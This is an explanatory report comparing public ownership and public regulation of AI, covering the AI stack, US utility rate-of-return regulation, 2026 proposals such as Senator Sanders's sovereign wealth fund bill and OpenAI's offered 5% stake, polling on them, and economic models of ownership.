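# Public ownership and public regulation as ways to make AI serve everyone

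## What public ownership and public regulation mean for AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches most people through products that private companies sell or give away, such as chatbots, coding assistants and search engine features. A government that wants AI to benefit everyone can change this in two broad ways. Under public ownership, a public body owns an asset, such as a model, a data centre or shares in a company, and has the right to decide how it is used. Under public regulation, the asset stays privately owned, and a public body sets and enforces rules on how its owner behaves.

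Governments have used both public ownership and regulation in electricity and water for more than a century, often within one country. Both are recent in AI. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes governments building their own cloud computing, datasets and models. Other public bodies have begun to write rules for private developers.

### The layers of the AI industry

Engineers and policy writers usually describe AI as a stack of layers, each depending on the one below. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, divides the stack into compute, data, models and applications.

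Compute means chips and the data centres that house them. Most AI runs on graphics processing units, which do many calculations at once, and one American company, Nvidia, supplies most of these. Nvidia also owns CUDA, the software programmers use to run its chips, which makes it harder for them to switch to a rival. A large data centre supplies tens of thousands of chips with power and cooling and connects them through fast networks. Elon Musk's company xAI built one in 2024 that began with 100,000 Nvidia chips and had 200,000 by the end of the year. Few firms can afford a data centre of that size, so most rent computing power, mainly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

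Data means the text, images and recordings a model learns from. Developers take much of it from the open web, but the owners of large online platforms also hold data that their rivals cannot get.

A model is a trained system made up of a design and a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

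Applications are the services that people use, such as ChatGPT and the hiring and marketing tools that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites.

The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) divides the AI stack differently, starting lower down with minerals and energy and adding skilled people as a resource that every layer needs. It concludes that almost no country can control the whole stack, because a few suppliers dominate several of its parts. A government therefore has to decide for each layer whether to own or regulate it, and its choice can differ from one layer to the next.

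At the compute layer, the European Union (EU) has AI Factories, supercomputing centres that governments fund and run with private partners. Saudi Arabia owns both data centres and AI models through one company, HUMAIN, which is developing an Arabic language model. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund holds 51% of HUMAIN and the state-controlled oil company Aramco holds 49%, according to *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026). The EU regulates the use of data without owning it, through copyright law that lets companies mine published works for commercial training unless the rights holder opts out.

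Spain's Alia, a language model built with public data on public computers, is publicly owned. It is also publicly regulated, because the EU's AI Act applies to public developers as well as private ones. Nvidia's CUDA software is neither, since it belongs to a private company and no regulator sets its terms, though general law, such as competition law, still limits what Nvidia may do with it.

### Forms of ownership and regulation

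| Approach | Form | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Public AI option | Provides an AI service alongside private ones, which people may use or ignore | Spain's Alia comes closest |
| Ownership | Public computing centre | Runs data centres and shares out time on them | EU AI Factories |
| Ownership | Equity stake | Holds shares in a private company, with or without votes and board seats | The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel |
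| Ownership | Nationalisation | Takes over a private company and runs it | Britain's takeover of its electricity companies in 1948 |
| Regulation | Safety and transparency rules | Makes developers assess risks, publish information and report incidents | The EU's AI Act |
| Regulation | Utility-style regulation | Requires equal treatment of customers, limits prices and imposes a duty to serve | US state regulation of electricity companies |
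| Regulation | Emergency order | Commands a company directly, under powers meant for emergencies or national defence | The 2023 US order that developers of the largest models report their safety tests |

Forms of public ownership differ most in how much control they give a government, from nationalisation, which gives it the whole company, to a small stake, which may give it only money. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*). If those shares carried no votes, they would give the public part of the profits but no say over prices, safety or who gets served.

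S. Yash Kalash, a policy researcher, argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) that nationalisation usually starts with government stakes in companies, subsidies, contracts and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure, and that by this definition it has already begun. The definition is too loose for comparing public ownership with regulation, because it counts a veto, which is a regulatory power, as a form of ownership. Kalash is right, though, that a government can gain influence over a company in small steps without ever deciding to own it.

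The phrase "public AI" also blurs the distinction between public ownership and public regulation. *Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from Harvard's Ash Center, uses a definition that covers both publicly owned layers of AI and utility-style regulation of private firms. Sieker and colleagues require public control, which can take the form of oversight or funding without ownership. They rank projects on six levels of "publicness", with PyTorch, a free programming tool released by Meta, at the bottom and Alia at the top. They place OLMo, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI that depends on commercial computing, one level below Alia. OLMo's success would be good news for open models but little evidence about state ownership, because no state owns it.

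### Access, accountability and capture

Public ownership and public regulation can be compared on three tests. The first is access, which covers who can use a service, what it costs them and how good it is. The evidence is mostly countable: prices for a comparable service, the share of people it reaches, waiting times, failures, and whether poor or remote customers get the same service as everyone else. Price, reach and quality all matter. A public computing centre that charges nothing but admits only university researchers does well on price and badly on reach, while a free chatbot much weaker than the paid version may reach many people but gives them a worse service. Quality is harder to measure in AI than in electricity because models' answers vary in quality in a way that kilowatt-hours do not.

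Accountability means that the people affected by a decision can find out what was decided, challenge it and get it changed. US electricity regulation is a useful yardstick. The Regulatory Assistance Project's introductory guide, *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018), describes what happens when a company wants to raise its prices. The company files evidence with a state commission and usually notifies its customers, and the procedure typically lasts about nine months. Consumer advocates and other interested groups can demand documents from the company and question its witnesses under oath. Members of the public can also speak, typically for three minutes or less. Anyone who took part can appeal to the courts, though judges mostly defer to the commission on questions of fact.

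Such rights matter little if no challenge ever succeeds, so the better evidence is how often challenges change the outcome. The guide also describes how parties can bypass the procedure by settling privately. These settlements can have a clear result without showing the trade-offs behind it, and a commission that accepts many of them can lose touch with the evidence. Public ownership does not guarantee accountability either. Voters can remove a government, but they rarely vote on how a state-owned company treats its customers, and an AI model owned by a ministry could be as opaque as one owned by a company.

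Capture occurs when a public body serves a narrow interest instead of the public. The term usually refers to regulators, who depend on the industry for information and sometimes for their next job. Public owners face a similar risk from the politicians who control them. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The government has no business in AI* predicts that one administration would insist that only union members staff the government's data centre, and another would change which newspapers the government's model treats as reliable. These predictions illustrate how capture could happen, but they are not evidence of how often it does.

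Equity stakes combine the two dangers. Kalash points out that a government could become a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority all at once, and might then hesitate to investigate a firm whose share price it cares about. The company could gain political protection by giving up only a few per cent of its shares. Kalash would put any stake in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with its voting rights capped or suspended. That would protect the regulator's independence, but a shareholder without votes cannot use its shares to make AI cheaper or safer.

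A convincing case for capture must show that a decision harmed the public to benefit a narrow group, and that there was a channel of influence, such as money, jobs, appointments or control of information. Showing that a regulator agreed with the industry is not enough, because the industry may have been right. The same standard has to apply to a minister who pressures a public broadcaster and to a commission that lets an electricity company overcharge.

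### Natural monopoly and rate-of-return regulation

Much of the argument for treating AI companies like electricity companies depends on the idea of natural monopoly. An industry is a natural monopoly when one provider can meet all the demand at a lower total cost than two or more could. John Stuart Mill noticed in 1848 that London could have cheaper gas and water if rival companies stopped laying duplicate pipes. Competition in such an industry does not last, and the surviving firm can charge too much and supply too little.

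One remedy is for the government to own the monopoly. The usual American remedy is to leave it in private hands under what lawyers call the regulatory compact. The company must serve everyone in its area who can pay the approved price, and the regulator lets it charge enough to cover its costs. The compact is not a literal contract. The US Supreme Court has never recognised it, and some regulated companies have gone bankrupt.

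Rate-of-return regulation is the method by which the regulator works out what "enough" is. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, training material from the association of US state utility regulators, gives the formula:

allowed revenue = (rate base × rate of return) + operating expenses + depreciation + taxes

The rate base is what the company has invested in plant that serves its customers, minus the wear already charged to them. The rate of return is the yearly percentage that the company may pay to its lenders and shareholders on that investment. Jamison, in *Rate of Return*, works through an invented company:

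- The rate base is $30 million. Lenders supply half of it at 10% interest and shareholders the other half at an allowed return of 14%, so the overall return is 12%, or $3.6 million a year.
- Operating expenses are $1 million and depreciation is $1.5 million.
- Shareholders' profit is 14% of $15 million, or $2.1 million after tax. With a 25% tax rate the company must earn $2.8 million before tax to pay them that, so customers also cover $0.7 million in tax.
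- Allowed revenue is therefore 3.6 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.7 = $6.8 million. The regulator sets prices that should bring in this amount at the expected level of sales.

The parties fight hardest over the return to shareholders, because nobody can observe what return investors need. Raising it from 14% to 15% in Jamison's example would add $150,000 to profit and $50,000 to tax, and customers would pay both. In July 2026, S&P Global (2026) listed a proposed settlement for Texas-New Mexico Power that would allow a 7.40% return on a rate base of $1.546 billion, or about $114 million a year. Shareholders, who supply 45% of the capital and would earn 9.65% on it, would receive about $67 million of that. US regulators allowed electricity shareholders an average of 9.84% in the first half of 2026, the same as in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026*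 (2026).

Under this method, profit depends on how much the company has invested, so a company whose allowed return is higher than its investors require gains by building things that nobody needs. Economists call this well-known flaw the Averch-Johnson effect. If the shareholders in Jamison's example required only 10%, every $1 million of unneeded plant would give them $20,000 a year more than they required, and customers would pay about $143,000 a year for that plant before depreciation. A regulator can refuse to count plant that is not "used and useful", but it has to identify that plant first. The return is also, in NARUC's words, "authorized (not guaranteed)", which gives managers some reason to control costs, though surcharges that pass particular costs straight to customers weaken that reason.

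Whether AI is a natural monopoly is disputed. Sieker and colleagues say it has traits of one because chips and training are expensive, switching cloud providers is difficult, and early firms gain an advantage from their users' data. These facts explain why few firms compete, but they do not show that a single firm could supply the market most cheaply, and several companies do sell rival frontier models. The same white paper also notes that developers can use a strong model to train a smaller one that keeps much of its ability, a technique called distillation, so control of computing power does not guarantee a lasting lead in models.

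In a similar debate over electricity, some US states decided from the 1990s that only the wires were a natural monopoly and opened power generation to competition. The case for utility-style regulation of AI may likewise be stronger for data centres than for the models that run on them. Setting prices would be difficult for both, because the Supreme Court held in 1923 that a utility is entitled to a fair return but not to the profits of a speculative venture, and investment in frontier AI is speculative.

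### Why older industries supply much of the evidence

AI laws and publicly owned models are only a few years old, and capture can take decades to develop. Older industries have longer records, and each resembles AI in a different way. In electricity and water, public and private companies do nearly the same job, sometimes in neighbouring towns, and both industries depend on costly networks. Broadcasters, like the makers of chatbots, choose what information reaches millions of people, so their history shows what politicians do with a state-owned source of information. In health care, governments have set up public services that compete with private ones, as a public AI option would.

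Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A written proposal shows who would hold which powers, but not whether they would use them well. An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions, which helps identify the facts on which a disagreement depends. Statistical comparisons can show that publicly owned companies charge less on average, but they can't show that ownership is the reason. A town with a public electricity company may simply have cheap hydropower nearby. Natural experiments, in which a law or an accident changes who owns the service in some places and not in others, come closer to showing cause. Researchers compare the two groups before and after the change, and the results hold firmly only for those places and years.

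Trials of public options can show whether people use a public service and whether private rivals cut their prices in response. Case histories can show how capture happened, decision by decision, but not how common it is, because historians tend to pick striking cases. Evidence from AI itself applies without analogy to other fields, but it covers only a short period.

Findings about prices are the least likely to apply to AI. Power stations and water mains last for decades, while AI chips and models go out of date in a few years, so a pricing method that recovers costs slowly suits electricity far better than AI. Findings about accountability and capture probably apply better, because they concern the incentives of officials, politicians and company managers, which depend less on the technology.

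## What the current proposals would do

American politicians, researchers and AI companies published several plans in 2026 for giving the public a share in AI. Depending on the plan, the public would own anything from a rival AI service to half of every large AI company, and some plans add rules or taxes. None is law, but some are detailed enough to show who would hold power and whether their figures add up.

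### A public AI option

Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (not Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill comes later in this section) advocate a public AI option. In the version they describe in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), public institutions would develop and run the models, and private companies would have to match or beat them to win customers.

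The pressure on private companies would depend on how good the public model was. A customer who needs a frontier model will not switch to a much weaker one because it is cheap. Sanders and Schneier's main example is Apertus, a Swiss public model. They praise its openness, use of renewable power and respect for copyright, but concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. A model like that could shame private companies over how they build AI, but it would put little pressure on their prices. Sanders and Schneier also give no budget and do not explain who would appoint the managers, so it is hard to judge how easily politicians could capture the service.

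Some proposals would raise money from AI companies through taxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing the energy that data centres use, and another idea is to tax tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure use. A government that relied on such taxes would have no share price to protect, as it would if it owned shares in the companies. But companies would probably pass part of the tax on to customers, making AI more expensive, and a tax on use would miss the gains that shareholders make when a company's value rises faster than its sales.

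### Publicly owned layers and neutrality rules

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, would have the government own some layers of AI and regulate private companies in the others much as states regulate utilities. Its director, Ganesh Sitaraman, and the law professor Tejas Narechania set out the legal tools in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Structural separation stops a company from operating at two layers at once, for example by renting out computing power and also selling models that run on it. Non-discrimination rules require a company to serve similar customers on similar terms. The title of the centre's 2026 paper, *AI Neutrality*, recalls net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

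In 2025, Anthropic sharply cut the coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models after reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Under a neutrality rule, Windsurf could have complained to a regulator, and Anthropic would have had to justify treating it differently from other customers. Neutrality is much easier to apply to AI than price control because the regulator would not need to work out a fair return on Anthropic's investment.

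Neutrality rules have two weaknesses. A company can obey them while overcharging everyone, so they protect small rivals better than they protect users. AI companies also need to refuse some customers for safety reasons, and a regulator would have to tell a genuine safety refusal from an attack on a competitor. Public ownership of a layer could help with the price problem, because a government that runs its own data centre knows roughly what computing costs and can tell when a private supplier charges far more.

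### OpenAI's 5% and President Trump's interest in stakes

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold shares in AI companies and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Fortune (2026) described a version in which the companies would donate the shares. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5% stake in the company. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that the talks were very preliminary.

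President Trump had already welcomed the idea, telling reporters in June that a stake would make Americans partners in AI and "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). The White House did not say how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with one. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to help fund Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A single fund could vote all the shares together, whereas spreading them over millions of children's accounts would give the public money but almost no control over the companies.

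According to Fortune, Congress would probably have to authorise the government to hold the shares, or a government-affiliated body would have to hold them instead. The administration has already invested in other companies without a general law. The People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank that supports public ownership, counts around $27 billion in shares and debt that the administration has acquired across 29 companies.

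### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would take a share ten times as large, by law. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies trained their models on the work of millions of writers, artists and scientists without permission or payment, so the public should share the wealth.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in June 2026, would apply to any company that earns more than $200 million a year from one or more of these businesses:

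- AI data centres
- chips, networking equipment and storage for AI
- developing, distributing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks
- advanced robotics

This list goes far beyond the companies in Sanders's argument. Nvidia would have to give up half its shares, though it made its money mainly by selling chips, not by copying books.

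AI companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. The separated company could not lend to companies outside AI, share directors with them or form joint ventures with them. Google's parent, Alphabet, would therefore have to turn its AI business into an independent company in three months. The US government's breakup of the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s took two years from the settlement.

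Each company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would create 100 new ones for the government. The government would then own half of the company's 200 shares. The company would lose no cash, but a founder's 20% stake would fall to 10%. The government would receive the same proportion of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes.

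The rule for later share issues would cost private shareholders more than the one-time tax suggests. Whenever a company issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the government free of charge. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the tax, with the government and private shareholders owning $100 billion each. It then raises $20 billion from new investors:

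- The company is now worth $220 billion.
- The government still owns half, which is now $110 billion.
- The new investors own $20 billion, because they would not pay more than their shares are worth.
- The earlier private shareholders are left with $90 billion.

Every dollar the company raises therefore costs its existing private shareholders 50 cents. Frontier AI developers raise money often and pay many of their staff in shares, so the rule would push them to borrow more or grow more slowly. Investors would also pay less for shares in smaller companies that they expected to pass $200 million in sales and owe half of their equity.

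### Who would control the fund

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would hold the shares and cast the votes. The president would appoint its seven members, with Senate approval, for five-year terms. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would write the candidate lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House would write them for the other three. When one party controls both chambers, its leaders would write every list, though Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. The opposition's senior committee members would have a right to be consulted on five seats. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, although party leaders could fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents.

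The bill has strong rules against capture by industry. Commissioners could not own shares in a covered company, could not have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not take a job with one for five years afterwards. Protection from the president is weaker. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but identical wording protects members of the Federal Trade Commission, and President Trump dismissed two of them in 2025 without citing any of those grounds.

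The commission would choose as many of each company's directors as its shares allowed. With half of the votes, it could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. Many small shareholders do not vote, so the commission would often win. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even when this cost the company money, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

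None of those goals requires lower prices or service for people who cannot afford AI, so the bill would do less for access than its supporters might expect. The commission would also be only partly accountable to the public. It would have to publish its votes every quarter, which is more than most shareholders disclose, but the bill does not provide a public hearing for questioning its decisions. US electricity regulators hold such hearings when a company wants to raise its prices.

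### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 a person

Bernie Sanders's Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people, which matches the office's figure.

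A half share worth $7 trillion means the covered companies are worth $14 trillion together. The best-known AI developers account for only a small part of that. The People's Policy Project valued the government's half of Anthropic, OpenAI and a separated Google AI business at just over $1 trillion. Most of the value in the senator's estimate must come from chipmakers and data centre owners, above all Nvidia, which was worth about $5 trillion.

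The table applies the bill's 5% payout to three sizes of public stake. OpenAI has not proposed a payout rate, so its row shows what the bill's rate would produce.

| Public stake | Value | 5% a year | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill, his office's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,020 |
| Sanders bill, three AI developers only | about $1 trillion | $50 billion | about $146 |
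| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | about $6 |

Under the bill, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, but no payout "shall require the sale" of shares. Without sales, the fund's income would be the companies' dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the public to get $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

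The AI companies could not come close to paying out 5% of their value a year. A company valued at more than 20 times its yearly profit cannot do so from profit, even if it invests nothing. Fortune (2026) called the leading AI start-ups "massively unprofitable". Nvidia makes large profits, but it paid only about $1 billion in dividends in the financial year that ended in January 2026. The fund's half would have been about $500 million, while a 5% payout on its Nvidia shares would need about $125 billion.

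The commission could use its votes to demand larger dividends. That would take money from research and data centres, and half of it would go to private shareholders. If all the companies paid out 1% of their value each year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 a person.

The commission could also sell shares, because the bill prevents a payout from forcing a sale but does not forbid one. If it sold 5% of its shares every year to pay the full amount, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. In the first year, it would lose its guaranteed power to block decisions. At current dividend levels, the bill therefore cannot deliver both of its main promises, a lasting half of the votes and about $1,000 a year. Keeping half of the votes would leave the public with only a small payment.

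Alaska's Permanent Fund, which the bill cites as a precedent, avoids this problem because it began with cash from surplus oil revenue, which the state invested. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund is now worth $91 billion. Its managers can trade investments without giving up control of anything the state cares about. The 2026 payments of $1,200 to each eligible resident total less than 1% of the fund, though Alaska also uses the fund to support its budget.

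Sanders's office adds that the companies would bear the loss if their value fell. The government would lose no money it had spent, but the public's payments would shrink. The $7 trillion estimate also assumes that investors would pay as much for AI shares after the bill passed as before. They would probably pay less for a company in which half of the directors could put other goals above profit.

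### Nationalising companies that fail

In August 2026, Schneier and Nathan Sanders went further, arguing in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them. They think this could happen because models cost a great deal to train, go out of date within months and face free rivals that are only a few months behind.

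The proposals would split AI companies in two. Public research laboratories, like the national laboratories that work on nuclear energy, would develop the models under Congress's oversight. The data centres would operate like public water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what they charge. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff, and staff would earn civil service pay.

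The plan's own diagnosis weakens the case for buying the companies. If free models are nearly as good as the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, a government could run the free models itself. The companies' scarce asset would be their staff, whom Schneier and Sanders would put on civil service pay. They accept that employees who want more money could leave for any private laboratory that could still afford them. The plan makes most sense if the whole industry collapses at once and the free models stop improving too.

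So far investors have not rejected Anthropic, whose shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November 2026. That valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Senator Sanders's bill would also forbid spending any of the fund to save a failing AI company.

### The state as owner and regulator

The main argument against any public stake is the conflict of interest that Kalash describes between owning a company and regulating it. Axios raised it about OpenAI's offer, since the government might have to decide whether to limit the release of a model that affected the value of its own shares. The temptation to allow the release would grow with the stake. If a safety decision cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose about $43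 billion.

Sanders and Schneier expect that a state with shares in AI companies would weaken rules, discourage competition and promote AI even where it is unsuitable. Like Kalash, they suspect that AI companies could use public stakes to gain favourable policy. Their main example is Norway, whose government has large holdings in oil companies. They think its dependence on that money has held back its climate policy. The example is suggestive, but Norway would depend on oil for taxes and jobs even if it owned no shares, so it is hard to know how much the shares matter.

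The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, fears that companies would use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep new competitors out and to win public contracts. It also worries about one owner holding half of every competing company. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but all of the government's directors would pursue the same five goals, so it would be hard to prove that similar votes broke the rule. This objection is strong, but the think tank overstates it when it says that owning shares in competing companies is generally illegal. Large investment funds routinely do so, and the law it cites bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competitors.

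Other critics think the government would have too much control. Dean Baker, a left-leaning economist quoted by the People's Policy Project, asks why progressives would give Trump more power over business when he already uses his office to enrich himself and silence critics. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that Senator Sanders wants to slow AI down, since he has also proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress passes safety laws. R Street finds it strange that he expects $7 trillion from an industry he is trying to block. The libertarian Cato Institute points to a survey in which a large majority of finance economists thought government stakes harm companies. Their opinion was about stakes in general, and AI companies may differ.

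The People's Policy Project answers that these objections contradict each other. Some critics predict that a state owner will chase profit and regulate too little, others that it will ignore profit and interfere too much. The group thinks the result depends on what the officials in charge want. It also argues that private ownership gives little protection from a determined president. Baker's example of Trump silencing critics involved CBS, in which the government owned no stake, and in June 2026 the administration used export controls to shut down an Anthropic model without owning any of the company.

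That reply shows that a president can pressure private companies, but owning shares could still add to that power. The think tank says that ownership gives the government finer and faster control than regulation. It cites US Steel, where Trump used a "golden share", which carries veto rights, to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois. A bad government would gain the same control. The project also plays down Trump's power over existing state companies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company. In 2025 he dismissed several of its directors, leaving too few for the board to make major decisions for months.

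The two predictions are also compatible. The same government could regulate safety loosely when strict rules would lower the value of its shares, and pressure a company's directors when a chatbot's answers embarrassed the president. Both would be capture by politicians, the first for money and the second for power.

Senator Sanders's bill reduces the financial conflict of interest inside the commission, since its directors must put public goals ahead of profit, but it does not remove the conflict from Congress. Once voters received payments that rose and fell with AI share prices, members of Congress would have a reason to oppose any rule that lowered those prices. The existing 21% tax on corporate profits creates a weaker conflict, because it applies to new and old companies in every industry and so gives officials little reason to protect particular firms.

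### Progress since June 2026 and public opinion

Neither stake proposal had become law or a firm deal in the months after it appeared. On 31 July Fortune reported that the administration had made little progress towards a national fund, which Trump first suggested in February 2025. The Sanders bill was still in committee in mid-August, according to BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call (2026) had judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Their control ends with the current Congress in January 2027, but Sanders will then have to introduce the bill again, and Trump could still veto it.

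Poll results on public stakes vary widely depending on the question. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 about a law that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock "to a fund owned by the American public". Of the 849 randomly chosen to read that "a Senator" had proposed the law, 69% supported it. The other 841 read Bernie Sanders's name instead, and 64% supported it. The five-point gap is within the sampling error for groups of that size.

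Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the proposal when the question didn't name the senator. Republican support was 48% when it did. But the published answers did not include "not sure", and only 21% of those who saw the version without the name supported the proposal strongly. The same survey found more support for regulation, with 89% wanting AI companies to publish safety test results and 81% wanting the government to be able to block a risky system.

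CNBC found much less support when it asked voters a broader question in July. According to Opinion Today, a newsletter about polls, 19% thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of US companies, 49% did not, and 32% were undecided. CNBC named the government as the owner, asked about every industry and let respondents say they were undecided, so the two results do not contradict each other. People may like the idea of owning AI shares themselves and still distrust the government that would hold them.

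A third poll covered only Democratic voters. Far more of them supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it, according to the People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), whose author commissioned the poll. This is useful evidence about the party's next presidential primary, but not about national opinion. None of the three polls asked people to choose between public ownership and regulation of AI companies.

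## What economic theory predicts

Economists developed most of their models of public ownership and regulation before modern AI, with prisons, power stations and state airlines in mind. The models are still useful for AI because each identifies facts that would favor public ownership or regulation. The most important fact is how fully a government can write down and enforce what the public wants from a service.

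### When ownership makes no difference

David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1987 that, under ideal conditions, a government can get the same result from a private company as from a public one. Suppose a government wants an AI tutor for its schools. It could auction the right to run the tutor and promise the winner payments equal to the value of the service to society, paying more when pupils learn faster and less for every wrong answer. The winner would then profit only by doing what the public wants, and competition between bidders would remove any excess profit.

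The conditions are demanding. Bidders have to know equally little about their future costs, be willing to bear risk, and trust the government to keep paying after they have spent their money. Above all, the government has to list everything it cares about in terms a court could check. Regulation faces the same problem, because a rule is in effect a contract that the government imposes. If the rules covered every quality that mattered, it would make little difference who owned the model.

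Sappington and Stiglitz thought the main practical difference between public and private ownership was how easily a government can intervene later. It can change its orders to its own agency more easily than it can change its terms with a private company. That helps a government correct mistakes, but it also helps ministers who want to interfere for their own benefit.

### When rules leave things out

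Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, studied who should own a service when the contract for it has gaps, as real contracts do. In their model, a manager runs a facility such as a prison for a fixed price. After signing the contract, the manager can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs that also lower quality, such as hiring fewer guards. The contract is too vague to forbid the cuts or reward the improvements, so the owner decides whether to adopt them. If the manager and the government have to negotiate over an idea, they split the gain equally.

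A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval, keeps the whole saving and bears none of the harm the cuts cause. To be paid for an improvement, the owner must negotiate with the government and so gets half of the improvement's value. A public manager needs the government's approval for both cost cuts and improvements. The government counts the harm from a cost cut, so the manager gets half of what is left after subtracting that harm from the saving.

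An AI company might cut costs by answering some questions with a smaller, cheaper model than its customers expect. Suppose that the effort to make such cuts costs *e*, saves 4√*e* and does *k*√*e* of harm to quality, all in millions of dollars, where *k* measures how harmful the cuts are.

- A private owner chooses *e* to make 4√*e* − *e* as large as possible. One more unit of effort saves 2/√*e*, which equals its cost of 1 when *e* = 4.
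- A public manager whom the government cannot replace maximises ½(4 − *k*)√*e* − *e*, which gives √*e* = (4 − *k*)/4.
- The best choice for society counts the whole saving and all of the harm, which gives √*e* = (4 − *k*)/2.

The table shows the net gain to society, which is the saving minus the harm and the cost of the effort.

| Harm (*k*) | Private owner | Public manager | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
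| 1 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 2.25 |
| 4/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 3 | −2.00 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The private owner puts in the same effort however harmful the cuts are. When *k* is 1, the owner spends 4 to save 8 and does 2 of harm, so society gains 2. When *k* is 3, the same cuts do 6 of harm and leave society worse off than if nobody had looked for savings. The public manager does much less of everything and saves only 1 when *k* is 3. Public ownership becomes better than private ownership once *k* rises above 4/3.

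Regulation changes the comparison if it makes the private owner pay for the harm. Suppose that *k* is 3 and a regulator can detect and charge for half of the harm. The owner cuts less, but society still loses 0.31. The regulator has to charge for five-sixths of the harm before private ownership does as well as public ownership. If the regulator could charge for all of the harm, private ownership would reach the best possible result. The case for regulation over public ownership therefore depends on how much of the harm a regulator can measure.

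Public managers gain less from their ideas if the government can replace them. If the government could carry out half of a manager's ideas with someone else in charge, the manager's share of the gain would fall from a half to a quarter. The value of *k* at which public ownership becomes better would then rise from 1.33 to 1.71.

Improvements in quality can outweigh the harm from cuts. Suppose that effort costing *i* adds 8√*i* to quality. A private owner, who keeps half of the value, produces a net gain of 12, while a replaceable public manager, who keeps a quarter, produces 7. The private owner's advantage of 5 is larger than the public manager's advantage of 2.11 on cuts when *k* is 3. On these assumptions, private ownership of frontier AI could be the better choice even if companies' cuts do serious harm, as long as their inventions are valuable enough.

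### Prisons, weapons and armies

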